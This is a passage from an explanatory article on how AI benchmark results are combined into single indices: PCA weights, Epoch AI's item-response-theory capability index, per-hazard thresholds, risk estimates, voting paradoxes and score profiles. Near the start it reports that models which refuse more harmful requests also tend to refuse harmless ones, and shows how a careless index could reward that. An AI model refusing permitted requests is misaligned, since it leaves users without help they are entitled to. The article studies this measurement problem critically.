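PCA gives the most weight to the tests that correlate most strongly with the others, which aren't necessarily the tests that matter most. In the earlier example, the two coding tests get 78% of the total weight and the biology test gets 22%, whereas equal weights would give coding 67%. PCA makes double counting worse here because the correlation between the coding tests raises the weight of both.

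For a safety index this could be a serious fault. Suppose the two coding tests measured insults and the biology test measured weapons advice, with the same correlations. The weapons test would get the smallest weight because it measures something the others do not. Even if the models' raw scores on it barely varied, a failure would be just as harmful.

PCA can even give a test the wrong sign. In the earlier study of 192 language models, models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. If an evaluator ran PCA on two refusal tests and a test of answering harmless requests, PC1 would give the third test the opposite sign from the other two. With refusal counted as positive, refusing harmless requests would raise a model's score. PC1 would still explain most of the variance, so the evaluator couldn't detect the problem from that percentage.

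Hobbhahn and colleagues largely avoid these problems by including only tests of general capabilities, where a higher score on any test means a more capable model. They prefer these to tests of specific failures or propensities. PCA is easier to justify for such tests than for an index meant to weigh different kinds of harm.

### How a ceiling enters the index

The formula has a maximum because each of its tests has one. A model that answers every question correctly gets

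2.60 + 3.27 + 2.30 + 1.98 − 5.25 = 4.90

and no future model can score higher on these four tests. The practical limit is probably lower, since some questions may have wrong answers in the key. The best model in the example, o3-mini, already had 3.11. That left 1.79 for all later progress, less than the 2.11 by which o3-mini led GPT-4o.

The remaining room for improvement is also uneven across tests. O3-mini scored 97% on HumanEval, so a perfect score there would add only 0.06 to its index, while a perfect score on GPQA-Diamond would add 1.1, about three fifths of its total possible improvement. Although the weights are nearly equal, the index increasingly depends on a single test at the top of the scale. Hobbhahn and colleagues would replace saturated tests every six months, which postpones the problem but also changes the scale.

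Recomputing the weights using only the best models can make things worse. Among the top six models in the example, the standard deviation on HumanEval is 3.9 points, compared with 23 for all 33. Repeated runs alone can produce a difference of 3 points, which is about 0.13 standard deviations in the full table but nearly 0.8 among the top six. Much of the variation in the top six's standardised HumanEval scores may therefore be chance.

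PCA offers some protection against noise, because a column of pure noise should correlate weakly with the others and get a small weight. With only six models, though, strong correlations can easily arise by chance. An evaluator can keep older and weaker models in the table to stabilise the weights, but the weights then depend largely on the differences between strong and weak models, and the best models still have similar scores on the saturated test.

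## The case for a fitted ability scale

A weighted sum of scores works best when every model has taken the same tests, whether people or PCA chose the weights. A table that Epoch AI published with an earlier edition of its index shows why. Llama 2 70B, an open model from 2023, scored 70% on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. The table has no GSM8K score for OpenAI's o3, but o3 scored 84% on a mock version of a hard American maths contest and 10% on FrontierMath, a much harder set that professional mathematicians wrote. Averaging each model's scores in the table would put Llama 2 ahead of o3, 70% to 47%, because o3's scores come from harder tests.

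People who favour a fitted ability scale argue that a score means little without knowing how hard the test was. They want a good score to count for more on a hard test, and they want models that took different tests to be comparable. Epoch AI advertised both features when it launched the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which is based on item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing. On the ECI, Llama 2 70B scored about 117 and o3 about 144.

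### Difficulty and discrimination

The most common form of IRT, the two-parameter logistic curve, gives the probability of a right answer to an item as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Discrimination sets how sharply the chance rises from there. With a = 1, a test-taker one unit above the difficulty has a 73% chance. With a = 2, the chance is 88%.

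The curve does not reward hard items quite as one might expect. When models answer the same items, the ability that best fits a model is the one at which

a₁x₁ + … + aₙxₙ = a₁P₁ + … + aₙPₙ

where x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P is the chance of a right answer at that ability. The left side, which contains everything the model did, doesn't include difficulty. A right answer to a hard item therefore earns no more than a right answer to an easy item with the same discrimination. Difficulty makes its contribution when models answer different items, because half marks on a hard set then imply more ability than half marks on an easy one.

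### Whole benchmarks as items

IRT normally needs to know which items each test-taker got right. For many AI benchmarks only the overall score is public, so Epoch AI treats each whole benchmark as if it were one item with a score between 0 and 1. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is otherwise the same:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which is Epoch AI's term for discrimination. Epoch AI compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. The first three rows below are from Epoch AI, and the last two follow from the formula.

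| ECI | Expected score on WeirdML | Expected score on ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 165 | 83% | 98% |
| 170 | 88% | 99% |

A score of 59% on WeirdML is evidence of the same level of capability as a score of 72% on ARC-AGI. To go from 20% to 80%, a model needs about 13 more ECI points on ARC-AGI and about 35 on WeirdML. ARC-AGI therefore separates models near its own difficulty much better, but over a narrower range.

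The table also shows the effect of a ceiling. Raising ability from 145 to 150 increases the expected score on ARC-AGI by about 24 points, but raising it from 165 to 170 adds only about 1 point, or one answer on a test of 100 items. On WeirdML, going from 165 to 170 still adds 5 points.

IRT has a measure of how much an item reveals about ability, called information:

I = a²P(1 − P)

P(1 − P) is 0.25 when P is 50% and 0.0196 when P is 98%, so an item that a model has a 98% chance of answering correctly carries about one thirteenth as much information as one it has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Suppose a test has 100 independent items, all with the same difficulty and a discrimination of 0.21. The standard error of the ability estimate, which is 1 divided by the square root of the total information, is about 0.95 points for a model that gets 50 items right and about 3.4 points for one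 that gets 98 right.

This explains why hard tests count for more among strong models. Easy tests give very little information about them. Information also depends on the slope, so a steep test can lose its advantage as ability rises. At an ECI of 145, the formula gives nearly seven times as much information for ARC-AGI's slope as for WeirdML's, but by 165 it gives more for WeirdML's.

### Fitting everything at once

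Epoch AI estimates abilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that account for the whole score matrix. This addresses the method's apparent circularity, since it judges models by how they do on difficult benchmarks but infers that difficulty from capable models' low scores. The fit uses no information about release dates, developers or training compute.

Scores alone can't determine where zero is on the scale or how big a unit is. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the expected scores unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving every slope. Whoever builds the scale therefore has to fix two numbers. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and rescales everything else to match.

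Real scores also scatter around the curve. Epoch AI describes the scatter with a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1:

score ~ Beta(μk, (1 − μ)k), with k = (1 − 4s²) / 4s²

Here μ is the expected score and s is the benchmark's noise, the standard deviation at an expected score of 50%. In general, the standard deviation is 2s√(μ(1 − μ)). If s is 0.10, then k is 24, and the standard deviation is 10 points at an expected score of 50% and 2.8 points at 98%. Noise therefore shrinks near the ceiling, but the curve flattens faster. At 98%, the noise is 28% of its level at the midpoint, while each extra ECI point raises the expected score by only 8% as much as it does at the midpoint.

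The fit is Bayesian. It starts with a range of possible values for each unknown, called a prior, and uses the scores to find which combinations of values are plausible. The priors on ability and difficulty are wide and flat, while the fit estimates the typical slope and noise partly from the data. Epoch AI publishes the average of the plausible values for each model, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the model's capability if the assumptions hold. The two anchor models have no interval because their scores are fixed by definition, and the other models' intervals describe their positions relative to those two.

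A model gets an ECI only if at least four of its scores fall between 0.1 and 0.9. If it qualifies, its other scores count too, even those close to 0 or 1. Epoch AI moves perfect scores to 0.999 and zeros to 0.001, since a beta distribution can't produce exactly 0 or 1.

### The Rosetta Stone paper

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, presented an earlier version of the method. It used the same curve but fitted it by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. It anchored the scale to a benchmark instead of two models, giving WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale GPT-4 scored 1.60 and GPT-5 scored 2.65. One unit is roughly 24 ECI points.

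Least squares gives a single best value for each unknown. Ho and colleagues drew error bars by moving one value until the misfit grew by 5%, which shows how sensitive the fit is but not how probable any value is. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Barry (2026) gives better-justified uncertainty and direct comparisons between models as the reasons for switching to a Bayesian model. The rule for including models also changed. Ho and colleagues required scores on at least four benchmarks but accepted any score from 0% to 100%.

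The fit estimated 253 parameters from 1,324 scores, which covered about a fifth of the possible pairings of 179 models with 38 benchmarks. It explained an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on those with more than 25. It did worse on some specialised tests. Claude models scored higher than predicted on software engineering and lower on a test of recognising places from photographs. This raises the question of whether one ability is enough, and *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) uses four.

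Ho and colleagues changed their choices one at a time. They refitted the scale 100 times, dropping a random set of benchmarks each time. The median estimate of the best models' improvement was 0.54 units a year, compared with 0.55 in the main analysis, and 95% of the estimates lay between 0.43 and 0.64. Using a different benchmark as the anchor changed little. A straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted the data as well as the S-shaped logistic curve did, so the data provide no reason to prefer the logistic curve.

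The ability scale was also compared with time horizons from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured in human working time, that it can complete half of the time. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Scores on individual benchmarks accounted for a median of 62%, across the 18 benchmarks with enough data. FrontierMath reached 97%, but on only about ten models, where a high figure is easier to get by chance. The 85% result is among the best evidence for the scale because the fit did not use METR's measurements. However, the comparison mostly concerns software, and any two measures that rise over time will correlate.

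### Current readings

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, up from GPT-6 Astra's 169. The 20 points between the two anchors cover June 2024 to August 2025, and the 24 points from GPT-5 to Fable 5.2 cover about 15 months.

The new method also estimates the probability that one AI model is more capable than another. Astra has a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1 but only a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5. A ranking would put Astra ahead of both without showing this difference in confidence. The probabilities assume that the statistical model is correct, and they don't account for doubts about the choice of benchmarks.

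A model's score can change even if nobody retests it, because all results are fitted jointly. A new model's results can alter the estimated difficulty of a benchmark, and then the estimated ability of every other model that took it. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 166, three points below its November score. Bogaart and colleagues say that the switch to the Bayesian fit moved scores by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4, so the switch may not explain the whole drop. New benchmark results could account for the rest. Neighbouring models often move together in a refit, so comparing two models within one edition is safer than comparing one model's scores across two editions.

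### Anthropic's internal version

Anthropic uses the same approach to look for signs that AI progress is speeding up. Its system card for Claude Mythos Preview included an internal version of ECI. The day after publication, Anthropic (2026) revised the wording to distinguish this version from Epoch AI's public leaderboard.

According to the reader's notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them its own. Anthropic combines them with Epoch AI's public data, but the two sets have few links, so scores on the two scales aren't comparable. Outsiders also can't refit the internal index. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* criticizes Anthropic for sharing the results only as a plot, which meant the values had to be read off it. Epoch AI, by contrast, publishes its code.

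To detect an acceleration, Anthropic fits two connected straight lines to its models' scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 2 would mean that the pace of progress had doubled. Anthropic later reported that its best models had been gaining about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, and that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above that line, or about five months of progress at the old pace. The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses whether this was the start of a faster trend. Claude Opus 4.7, which came out afterwards, was only 1.0 point above the line, within the margin of error. It didn't affect the calculation because it was weaker than Mythos Preview.

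The evidence from the public index looked different. Todd notes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Epoch AI had not released a score for Mythos Preview, but that outside estimates put it on the existing trend. Two indices with the same formula could therefore give different results for the same model, likely because they use different benchmarks. Anthropic's benchmarks are mostly private. They may be harder and more relevant to its own research, or its models may be unusually well suited to them.

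Ho and colleagues tested this kind of detection on simulated data. It usually found a doubling of speed within two or three months, but it also falsely detected an acceleration in 38% of the simulations without one. That rate ranged from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. They recommend using the method to flag possible accelerations for further study. On the real data, they found that the pace rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year around April 2024, a factor of 1.95, just under their threshold of 2.

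A second study, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, used ECI and three other measures. The study found a clear acceleration in several of them around the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It warns that the speed-up may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check, because developers can't train models on them as easily.

### Selected results

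A fitted scale accounts for the difficulty of the tests each model took, so gaps in the score matrix distort it less than they distort an average. But it can't correct for developers who leave out disappointing results, because it doesn't take into account why a score is missing. Suppose a model takes five tests, each with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, and scores 60%, 55%, 50%, 45% and 40%. The average is 50%, so least squares gives it an ability of 150. If its developer doesn't publish the 40%, the average of the other four is 52.5% and the estimate rises to 151. One point is small compared with the 20 between the anchors, but it can change the order of closely matched models, and a developer with more results to choose from can gain more.

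Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may pick their best results. It also runs its own evaluations and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which appear whether or not the model did well. This reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because the developers' scores stay in the data.

Ho and colleagues tested for a related effect by comparing recent benchmarks on which at least one major developer had published a score with those on which none had. Models looked 0.12 units better on the first set, about a fifth of a year's progress at the study's estimated pace. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced differences nearly as large, so the result was not statistically significant. With only 19 benchmarks, though, the test could easily have missed a real effect. It also couldn't detect selective reporting within a popular benchmark, where a developer publishes only its good results,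 because it compared benchmarks rather than individual scores.

Developers can also train for the tests. Epoch AI says there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively than makers of closed ones. If so, the index would understate how far open-weight models trail closed models.

### Different test conditions

The formula gives each model a single capability value, but a model's score depends on how the evaluator runs it. In the earlier edition of the index, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 138.1 in its ordinary setting and 142.5 with a large allowance for reasoning. This 4.4-point difference is almost as large as the gap between Fable 5.2 and Astra.

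Epoch AI uses consistent settings in its own tests, but many outside benchmarks don't, and the software that connects the model to the task can differ between models. When Ho and colleagues had results for a model under several settings, they used the highest. The news site Aigazine reports that the index later adopted a similar rule, so that each model has one score rather than one per setting.

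Taking each model's best score is reasonable if we want to know how well the model can do. But the best of six attempts will usually be higher than the best of two, even if the models are equally good. Popular models get more attempts, so the rule probably favours them a little.

### Few links between old and new tests

Models that took both an old and a new benchmark connect the two on the scale. If few did, or if they all failed the new one, its difficulty is very uncertain. For example, if a model scores 5% on a new benchmark, the benchmark's difficulty is about 15 points above the model's ability if the slope is 0.2, but about 29 points above it if the slope is 0.1, and a few low scores aren't enough to tell which slope is right.

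Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Overestimating a benchmark's difficulty can make the first model to do well on it seem more capable than it is. Their estimates had more outliers when they included models with fewer scores.

Treating benchmarks as items also leaves the problem of double counting. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves and entering both gives its questions about twice the weight without adding evidence. The split would not change an analysis of individual questions. The fit also treats scores as independent after accounting for ability, so near-duplicate benchmarks make the uncertainty intervals too narrow.

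### What a point means

An ECI of 174 has no meaning by itself. Epoch AI says that a jump from 100 to 110 should in theory be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but this depends on the shape of the curve. Suppose we replaced every ability with its exponential and redrew the curves to match. Steady progress on the old scale would become accelerating progress on the new one, but every predicted score and the ranking would stay the same, so we couldn't use the data to decide which scale is right.

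This matters most for claims of acceleration. A bend in the trend shows that progress sped up on a scale built with logistic curves, which are convenient but not the only option. Other measures can support that choice. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, which has a unit people can understand. Rankings don't have this problem, because rescaling the abilities doesn't change them as long as the order stays the same.

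### When the tests run out

Unlike the PCA formula, Epoch AI's index has no maximum, and Epoch AI called it "saturation-proof" at its launch. It still needs some tests that the best models find difficult. If a model answered everything correctly, its scores would show only that it was beyond the hardest test, and its index value would depend largely on the priors and on how perfect scores are handled.

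The four-score rule prevents this by leaving such a model out. The formula shows when each benchmark stops counting towards the four. The expected score passes 90% at an ECI of about 156 on ARC-AGI and about 173 on WeirdML, which has a gentler slope. Astra, at 169, should score about 87% on WeirdML, so that result would count. Fable 5.2, at 174, should score about 91%, so it would need four other benchmarks. Actual scores vary around these expectations, but the number of usable benchmarks shrinks as models improve.

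A future model could therefore be the most capable yet have no ECI score. To prevent that, Epoch AI has to keep adding harder benchmarks before the old ones saturate. Each new benchmark starts with few scores, most of them low, just when the ranking of the best models depends on it.

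## The case for reporting several scores instead of one

An average, a principal component and an ability scale all reduce a model's results to one number. Some researchers would rather publish a profile, which lists a separate result for each hazard or behaviour. They can accept that many tests correlate, because two hazards may rise together across models and still call for different decisions about a particular model.

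### A threshold for each hazard

A model that helps someone make a biological weapon is dangerous no matter how truthfully it answers other questions. If its scores were averaged, a good score on truthfulness would offset a bad score on biological weapons. Some developers' safety frameworks prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each hazard.

In its system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI (2026) describes the model as its first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The framework also covers biological and chemical capabilities and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

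OpenAI also reports that Astra handles harmful requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model that reached only the High level. An index built from refusal tests would therefore have shown safety improving, even though Astra is much better at cyberattacks.

A weighted average can't reproduce a rule that requires safeguards whenever any one score reaches a threshold. Suppose two hazard tests run from 0 to 100, where higher is more dangerous, and a score of 80 on either one requires extra safeguards. Models with scores of 85 and 10, or 10 and 85, need the safeguards, while a model with 75 on both does not. The third model averages 75 under any weights, so the other two would both have to average more than 75. They can't, because their two averages always add up to 95. Reporting only the worst score would work here, but it wouldn't show which hazard had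 reached the threshold.

Developers need to know which hazard a safety score reflects because different hazards require different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations of one model. Fable, the version for general use, has additional safeguards that stop it from performing certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, so a single safety score for the underlying model would describe at most one of the two products.

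Thresholds still involve judgement. OpenAI relied on expert assessments as well as test results when it first concluded that it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities. Companies can also change their thresholds. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, objected that Anthropic had narrowed its description of the threat from new biological and chemical weapons. The description used to cover models that significantly help attackers in general, but now covers only models that can replace scarce, world-class experts. He considers this a weaker policy because fewer models would reach the threshold. A profile makes such a change easier to spot than an index does, but doesn't prevent it.

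### Severity and likelihood

Safety engineers define risk by how likely a failure is and how bad its consequences are. A pass rate on a fixed set of prompts measures neither. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% rely on pass-or-fail scoring. 81% test only risks that their designers defined in advance, typically with fixed prompts, and only two tested for risks that nobody had anticipated. Of the 36 that distinguish levels of severity, 14 give a principled reason for their levels. The counts come from manual coding, and Yu and colleagues advise treating them as trends rather than precise measurements.

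To estimate likelihood, they propose multiplying a model's failure rate by the share of real queries that fall into the category:

calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The table applies this to Claude 3 Haiku, using refusal rates from a safety benchmark and prevalences from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations.

| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real queries | Failures per million queries |
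|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 1,500 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 9,000 |

The last column is calculated from the formula. The review prints different values for the last two rows, apparently because the two were swapped. Violence has the lowest refusal rate, but sexual content produces six times as many failures because people ask about it far more often. The estimate assumes that models refuse real requests at the same rate as test prompts, which may not be true if the test prompts are more blatant.

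Frequency alone would make sexual content look like a far bigger problem than self-harm, even though one bad answer about self-harm may do much more damage. Yu and colleagues add severity in a second example, which estimates a platform's yearly liability for copyright violations by GPT-4 Turbo. They multiply a failure rate of 0.6% by a 1% share of risky queries, a 0.2% chance of legal action, 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is about $14,000, or about $1.25 million in a severe case with damages of $2.9 million. Several inputs are rough guesses, so Yu and colleagues offer the result only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

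This calculation also produces a single number, which is legitimate because damages have a common unit. The argument from severity is therefore a stronger objection to averaging pass rates than to combining results at all. But few harms have a price that most people would accept, and nobody has reliable estimates of how likely the rarest and worst harms are.

Likelihood also depends on how many people use a product. For a trial benchmark, Yu and colleagues tested chatbots on conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios involving suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. The researchers estimated that the burden of potential harm was about 14 times greater for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because they assigned its platform 59% of users and Claude's 3%. A regulator may want the burden estimate, but a parent choosing between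 the two chatbots would learn more from the failure rates.

The review also proposes that designers list the risks their benchmark leaves out, search for new kinds of failure, justify their severity levels, and report uncertainty. They would also record exact model and judge versions, check test conditions against real use, and revise the benchmark with the people affected by failures.

### Hazards without tests

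A hazard that no benchmark covers has a weight of zero in every index, even if the builder considers it important. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) examines how well public benchmarks cover the 13 capabilities and nine propensities named in the EU's Code of Practice. It uses 194,955 questions from six benchmarks, five of which major developers commonly report. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, labeled each question with the capabilities and propensities it tested. On a sample of 597 questions, the model's labels agreed well with those of human experts. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities.

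| Capability or propensity | Questions |
|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact) | 104,640 |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 |
| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities | 17 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Self-replication or self-improvement | 0 |
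| Automated AI research | 0 |

A question could count towards several categories. If an index pooled all the questions, a model could give dangerous answers to all 17 questions about weapons of mass destruction and lose less than 0.01 points out of 100.

Prandi and colleagues also grouped the categories under the code's four main risks. Coverage was 88.2% for harmful manipulation, 1.7% for weapons of mass destruction, 0.8% for cyberattacks and 0.4% for loss of control. Even these figures overstate coverage. Nearly all of the manipulation figure comes from questions about hallucination and bias, and only 642 questions concern manipulation itself. Most of the hallucination questions come from MMLU, a set of exam questions, where any wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination.

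Some of the classifications look doubtful. The model put 1,852 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam under a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, which is surprising for expert-written exam questions. The choice of benchmarks also affects which categories have no questions. Prandi and colleagues list a SecureBio test as one that OpenAI and Anthropic both use, but didn't include it among the six. They acknowledge that companies run more specialised evaluations, often confidentially. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports tests of automated AI research, a category with no questions in the study.

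The study therefore shows that these six popular benchmarks miss the gravest hazards, but it can't show that nobody tests for them. A profile could at least include a row marked "not tested". Prandi and colleagues recommend that regulators also use evidence from expert attacks on models (red-teaming) and from monitoring models in use, much of which is hard to include in an average.

### Voting among benchmarks

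An index builder can avoid comparing points on different scales by using only the order in which each test ranks the models. Each test then works like a voter and each model like a candidate. Unfortunately, voting has problems of its own. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, give an example from MMLU's formal logic questions, where three measures ranked three models as follows:

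| Measure | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Brevity | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three measures, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two, so majority voting across the measures produces a cycle instead of a ranking. Gordienko and colleagues searched combinations of accuracy and efficiency measures and found such cycles in 51 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

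In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about voting that also applies to benchmarks. With three or more models, no rule can turn every possible combination of test rankings into one consistent overall ranking and also meet three reasonable conditions. The first is that the rule ranks model A above model B if every test does. The second is that its order for A and B depends only on how the tests order those two, not on how they rank any other model. The third is that no single test always decides the result.

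Leaderboards that rank models by win rate, the share of comparisons a model wins, break the condition about C. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, illustrate this with nine tests:

| Number of tests | Ranking of A, B and C | Ranking after D joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| 3 | B, C, A | B, D, C, A |
| 2 | C, A, B | C, A, B, D |

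At first A and B tie with 10 wins each. After D is added, B has 19 wins and A has 16 (the paper reports 17 for A, but the rankings give 16). D loses to B on all nine tests but beats A on three, so adding D puts B ahead even though A and B stay in the same order on every test. The same thing happened with real models when Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 of them on MMLU's world history questions by their average rank on accuracy, speed and brevity. Adding Llama 2, the least accurate of all, moved Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

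Zhang and Hardt then measured how unstable existing test suites are. They defined a suite's diversity as how much its tests disagree about the ranking. For each of eleven suites that use win rates, they ranked the top fifth of the models and searched the remaining models for those that would change this ranking most if added. More diverse suites were less stable. The correlation between diversity and instability was 0.61 when they measured instability by the share of reversed pairs, and 0.50 when they measured it by the largest move of any model. In more than half of the suites, at least one model could move by at least half the length of the ranking.

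This is a worst-case search, so an ordinary new model would usually change the ranking less. The correlations are moderate, and Zhang and Hardt think their estimates of missing scores may have blurred them. Still, an evaluator who adds tests to cover more hazards should expect a less stable ranking if the new tests rank models differently from the old ones.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to averages of scores, because averages use the size of the gaps between models' scores. Adding a model leaves the other models' plain averages unchanged. To test seven suites that use averages, Zhang and Hardt instead replaced some of the correct answers in each test with random ones. This shrinks the gaps on a test without changing the models' expected order, so it has the same effect as lowering the test's weight. Diversity and instability were even more strongly correlated in these suites, at 0.96 and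 0.77 on the same two measures.

Gordienko and colleagues reply that Arrow's theorem concerns rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, while real tests produce much more orderly ones. Across many small groups of models and measures from MMLU, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in about 94% of cases, compared with 67% for random rankings. It did so in every case with three measures of accuracy, but in only 81% with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency. Majority voting works best when the measures agree, and it produces more cycles when doing better on one measure tends to mean doing worse on another, as can happen with refusal and helpfulness.

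### Between a profile and an index

Defenders of an index reply that readers will rank the models anyway. A journalist with a table of thirty results may average them or count first places, and either method imposes weights that nobody has examined.

Long profiles also make cherry-picking easier. If ten equally good models take thirty tests with independent results, each has a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of coming first on at least one, so almost every company could advertise a first place. Real tests overlap, which lowers the figure. Selective quotation is also easier to spot if an outside body publishes every result, but companies would still choose which results to quote.

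Claims about trends are harder to defend without a common scale. A change from High to Critical in cybersecurity shows which way one hazard is moving, but a scale with four or five levels can't show whether progress has doubled in speed. Measuring that means using something like Epoch AI's index and accepting its assumptions.

Without weights, we can use profiles to rank two models only if one does at least as well as the other on every test. If the models are equally good and the six tests are independent, the chance of that is about 3%. In the earlier table of Risk Index results, none of the four models beats another on all six tests. Combining the tests into a few sub-scores allows more comparisons. The grouping below is one of several possible, and lower scores indicate safer models.

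| Sub-score | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | Grok 4.3 | GLM 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse (jailbreaks, virology) | 43.4 | 62.8 | 67.0 | 87.1 |
| Honesty (miscalibration, lying) | 22.6 | 25.9 | 45.4 | 37.2 |
| Conduct in games (Machiavelli, TextQuests) | 38.4 | 38.2 | 28.8 | 39.3 |

Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 now both beat GLM 5.1 on every reported score, while the ranking within each of the other four pairs still depends on the weights. Within each group, however, good results can still offset bad ones, so GPT-5.5's misuse score of 62.8 does not show its 84.0 on the virology test.

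Minimum requirements prevent that. An evaluator could exclude every model that scores above 80 on jailbreaks or above 90 on virology, then rank the rest by their averages. Grok 4.3 would fail the first requirement and GLM 5.1 the second, leaving Claude Opus 4.7 ahead of GPT-5.5. The limits matter as much as the weights did, since lowering the virology limit to 80 would also exclude GPT-5.5. But hazard experts may find it easier to defend a limit on one test than a rule for how many points on virology equal a point on lying.

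Gordienko and colleagues suggest publishing only as much of a ranking as the tests support. If majority voting gives a consistent order, the evaluator publishes it. If not, the evaluator names the model that beats every other model or, if there is none, the smallest group whose members all beat every model outside it. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, a machine-learning repository, 40 gave a full ranking, 21 gave only a winner, 18 gave a shortlist and one gave nothing useful.

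An evaluator who prefers averages can publish the range of scores that plausible weights produce. If each of the six Risk Index tests gets at least 10% of the weight and the remaining 40% can be split in any way, Claude Opus 4.7 scores between 27.7 and 43.3, and GPT-5.5 between 29.3 and 59.0. These ranges overlap, but Claude Opus 4.7 leads by at least 1.6 points whenever both models are scored with the same weights. The range of the difference between two models is therefore more informative than a separate range for each. Claude Opus 4.7 also stays ahead of the other two models, while Grok 4.3 can finish anywhere from second to fourth.

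Such ranges can become very wide when many models are closely matched. One version of Zhang and Hardt's experiment with random answers kept at least half of each test's correct answers, which is like letting the weights differ by up to a factor of two. Among the top 100 models from the OpenLLM leaderboard, this moved one model by about 45 places.

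## How many dimensions capability benchmarks measure

A profile takes more effort to read than an index, and that effort is worthwhile only if its scores contain different information. Defenders of a single capability number say the scores mostly overlap, since one component can reproduce most of the score matrix. Critics care about what that component leaves out. Epoch AI itself warns that a highly specialised model can get a low ECI even if it is very capable in its own field.

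Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a PCA of the ECI's data, restricted to benchmarks from 2023 onwards and models with at least eight scores, with missing scores estimated. The first component accounted for about half of the variance and had only positive weights, which suggests that it reflects general capability. The second had positive weights on office tasks, computer use and the game Factorio, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. The five models with the highest scores on the second component were all Claude models, and the five with the lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness".

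### Choosing the number of dimensions

PCA produces components until no variance remains, so the analyst has to decide how many to keep. Factor analysis, which explains the correlations among tests by a smaller number of unobserved traits, also requires the analyst to choose how many traits to include. Unlike PCA, it gives each test its own error term, so a quirk of one test, such as an odd answer format, doesn't have to count as part of an ability.

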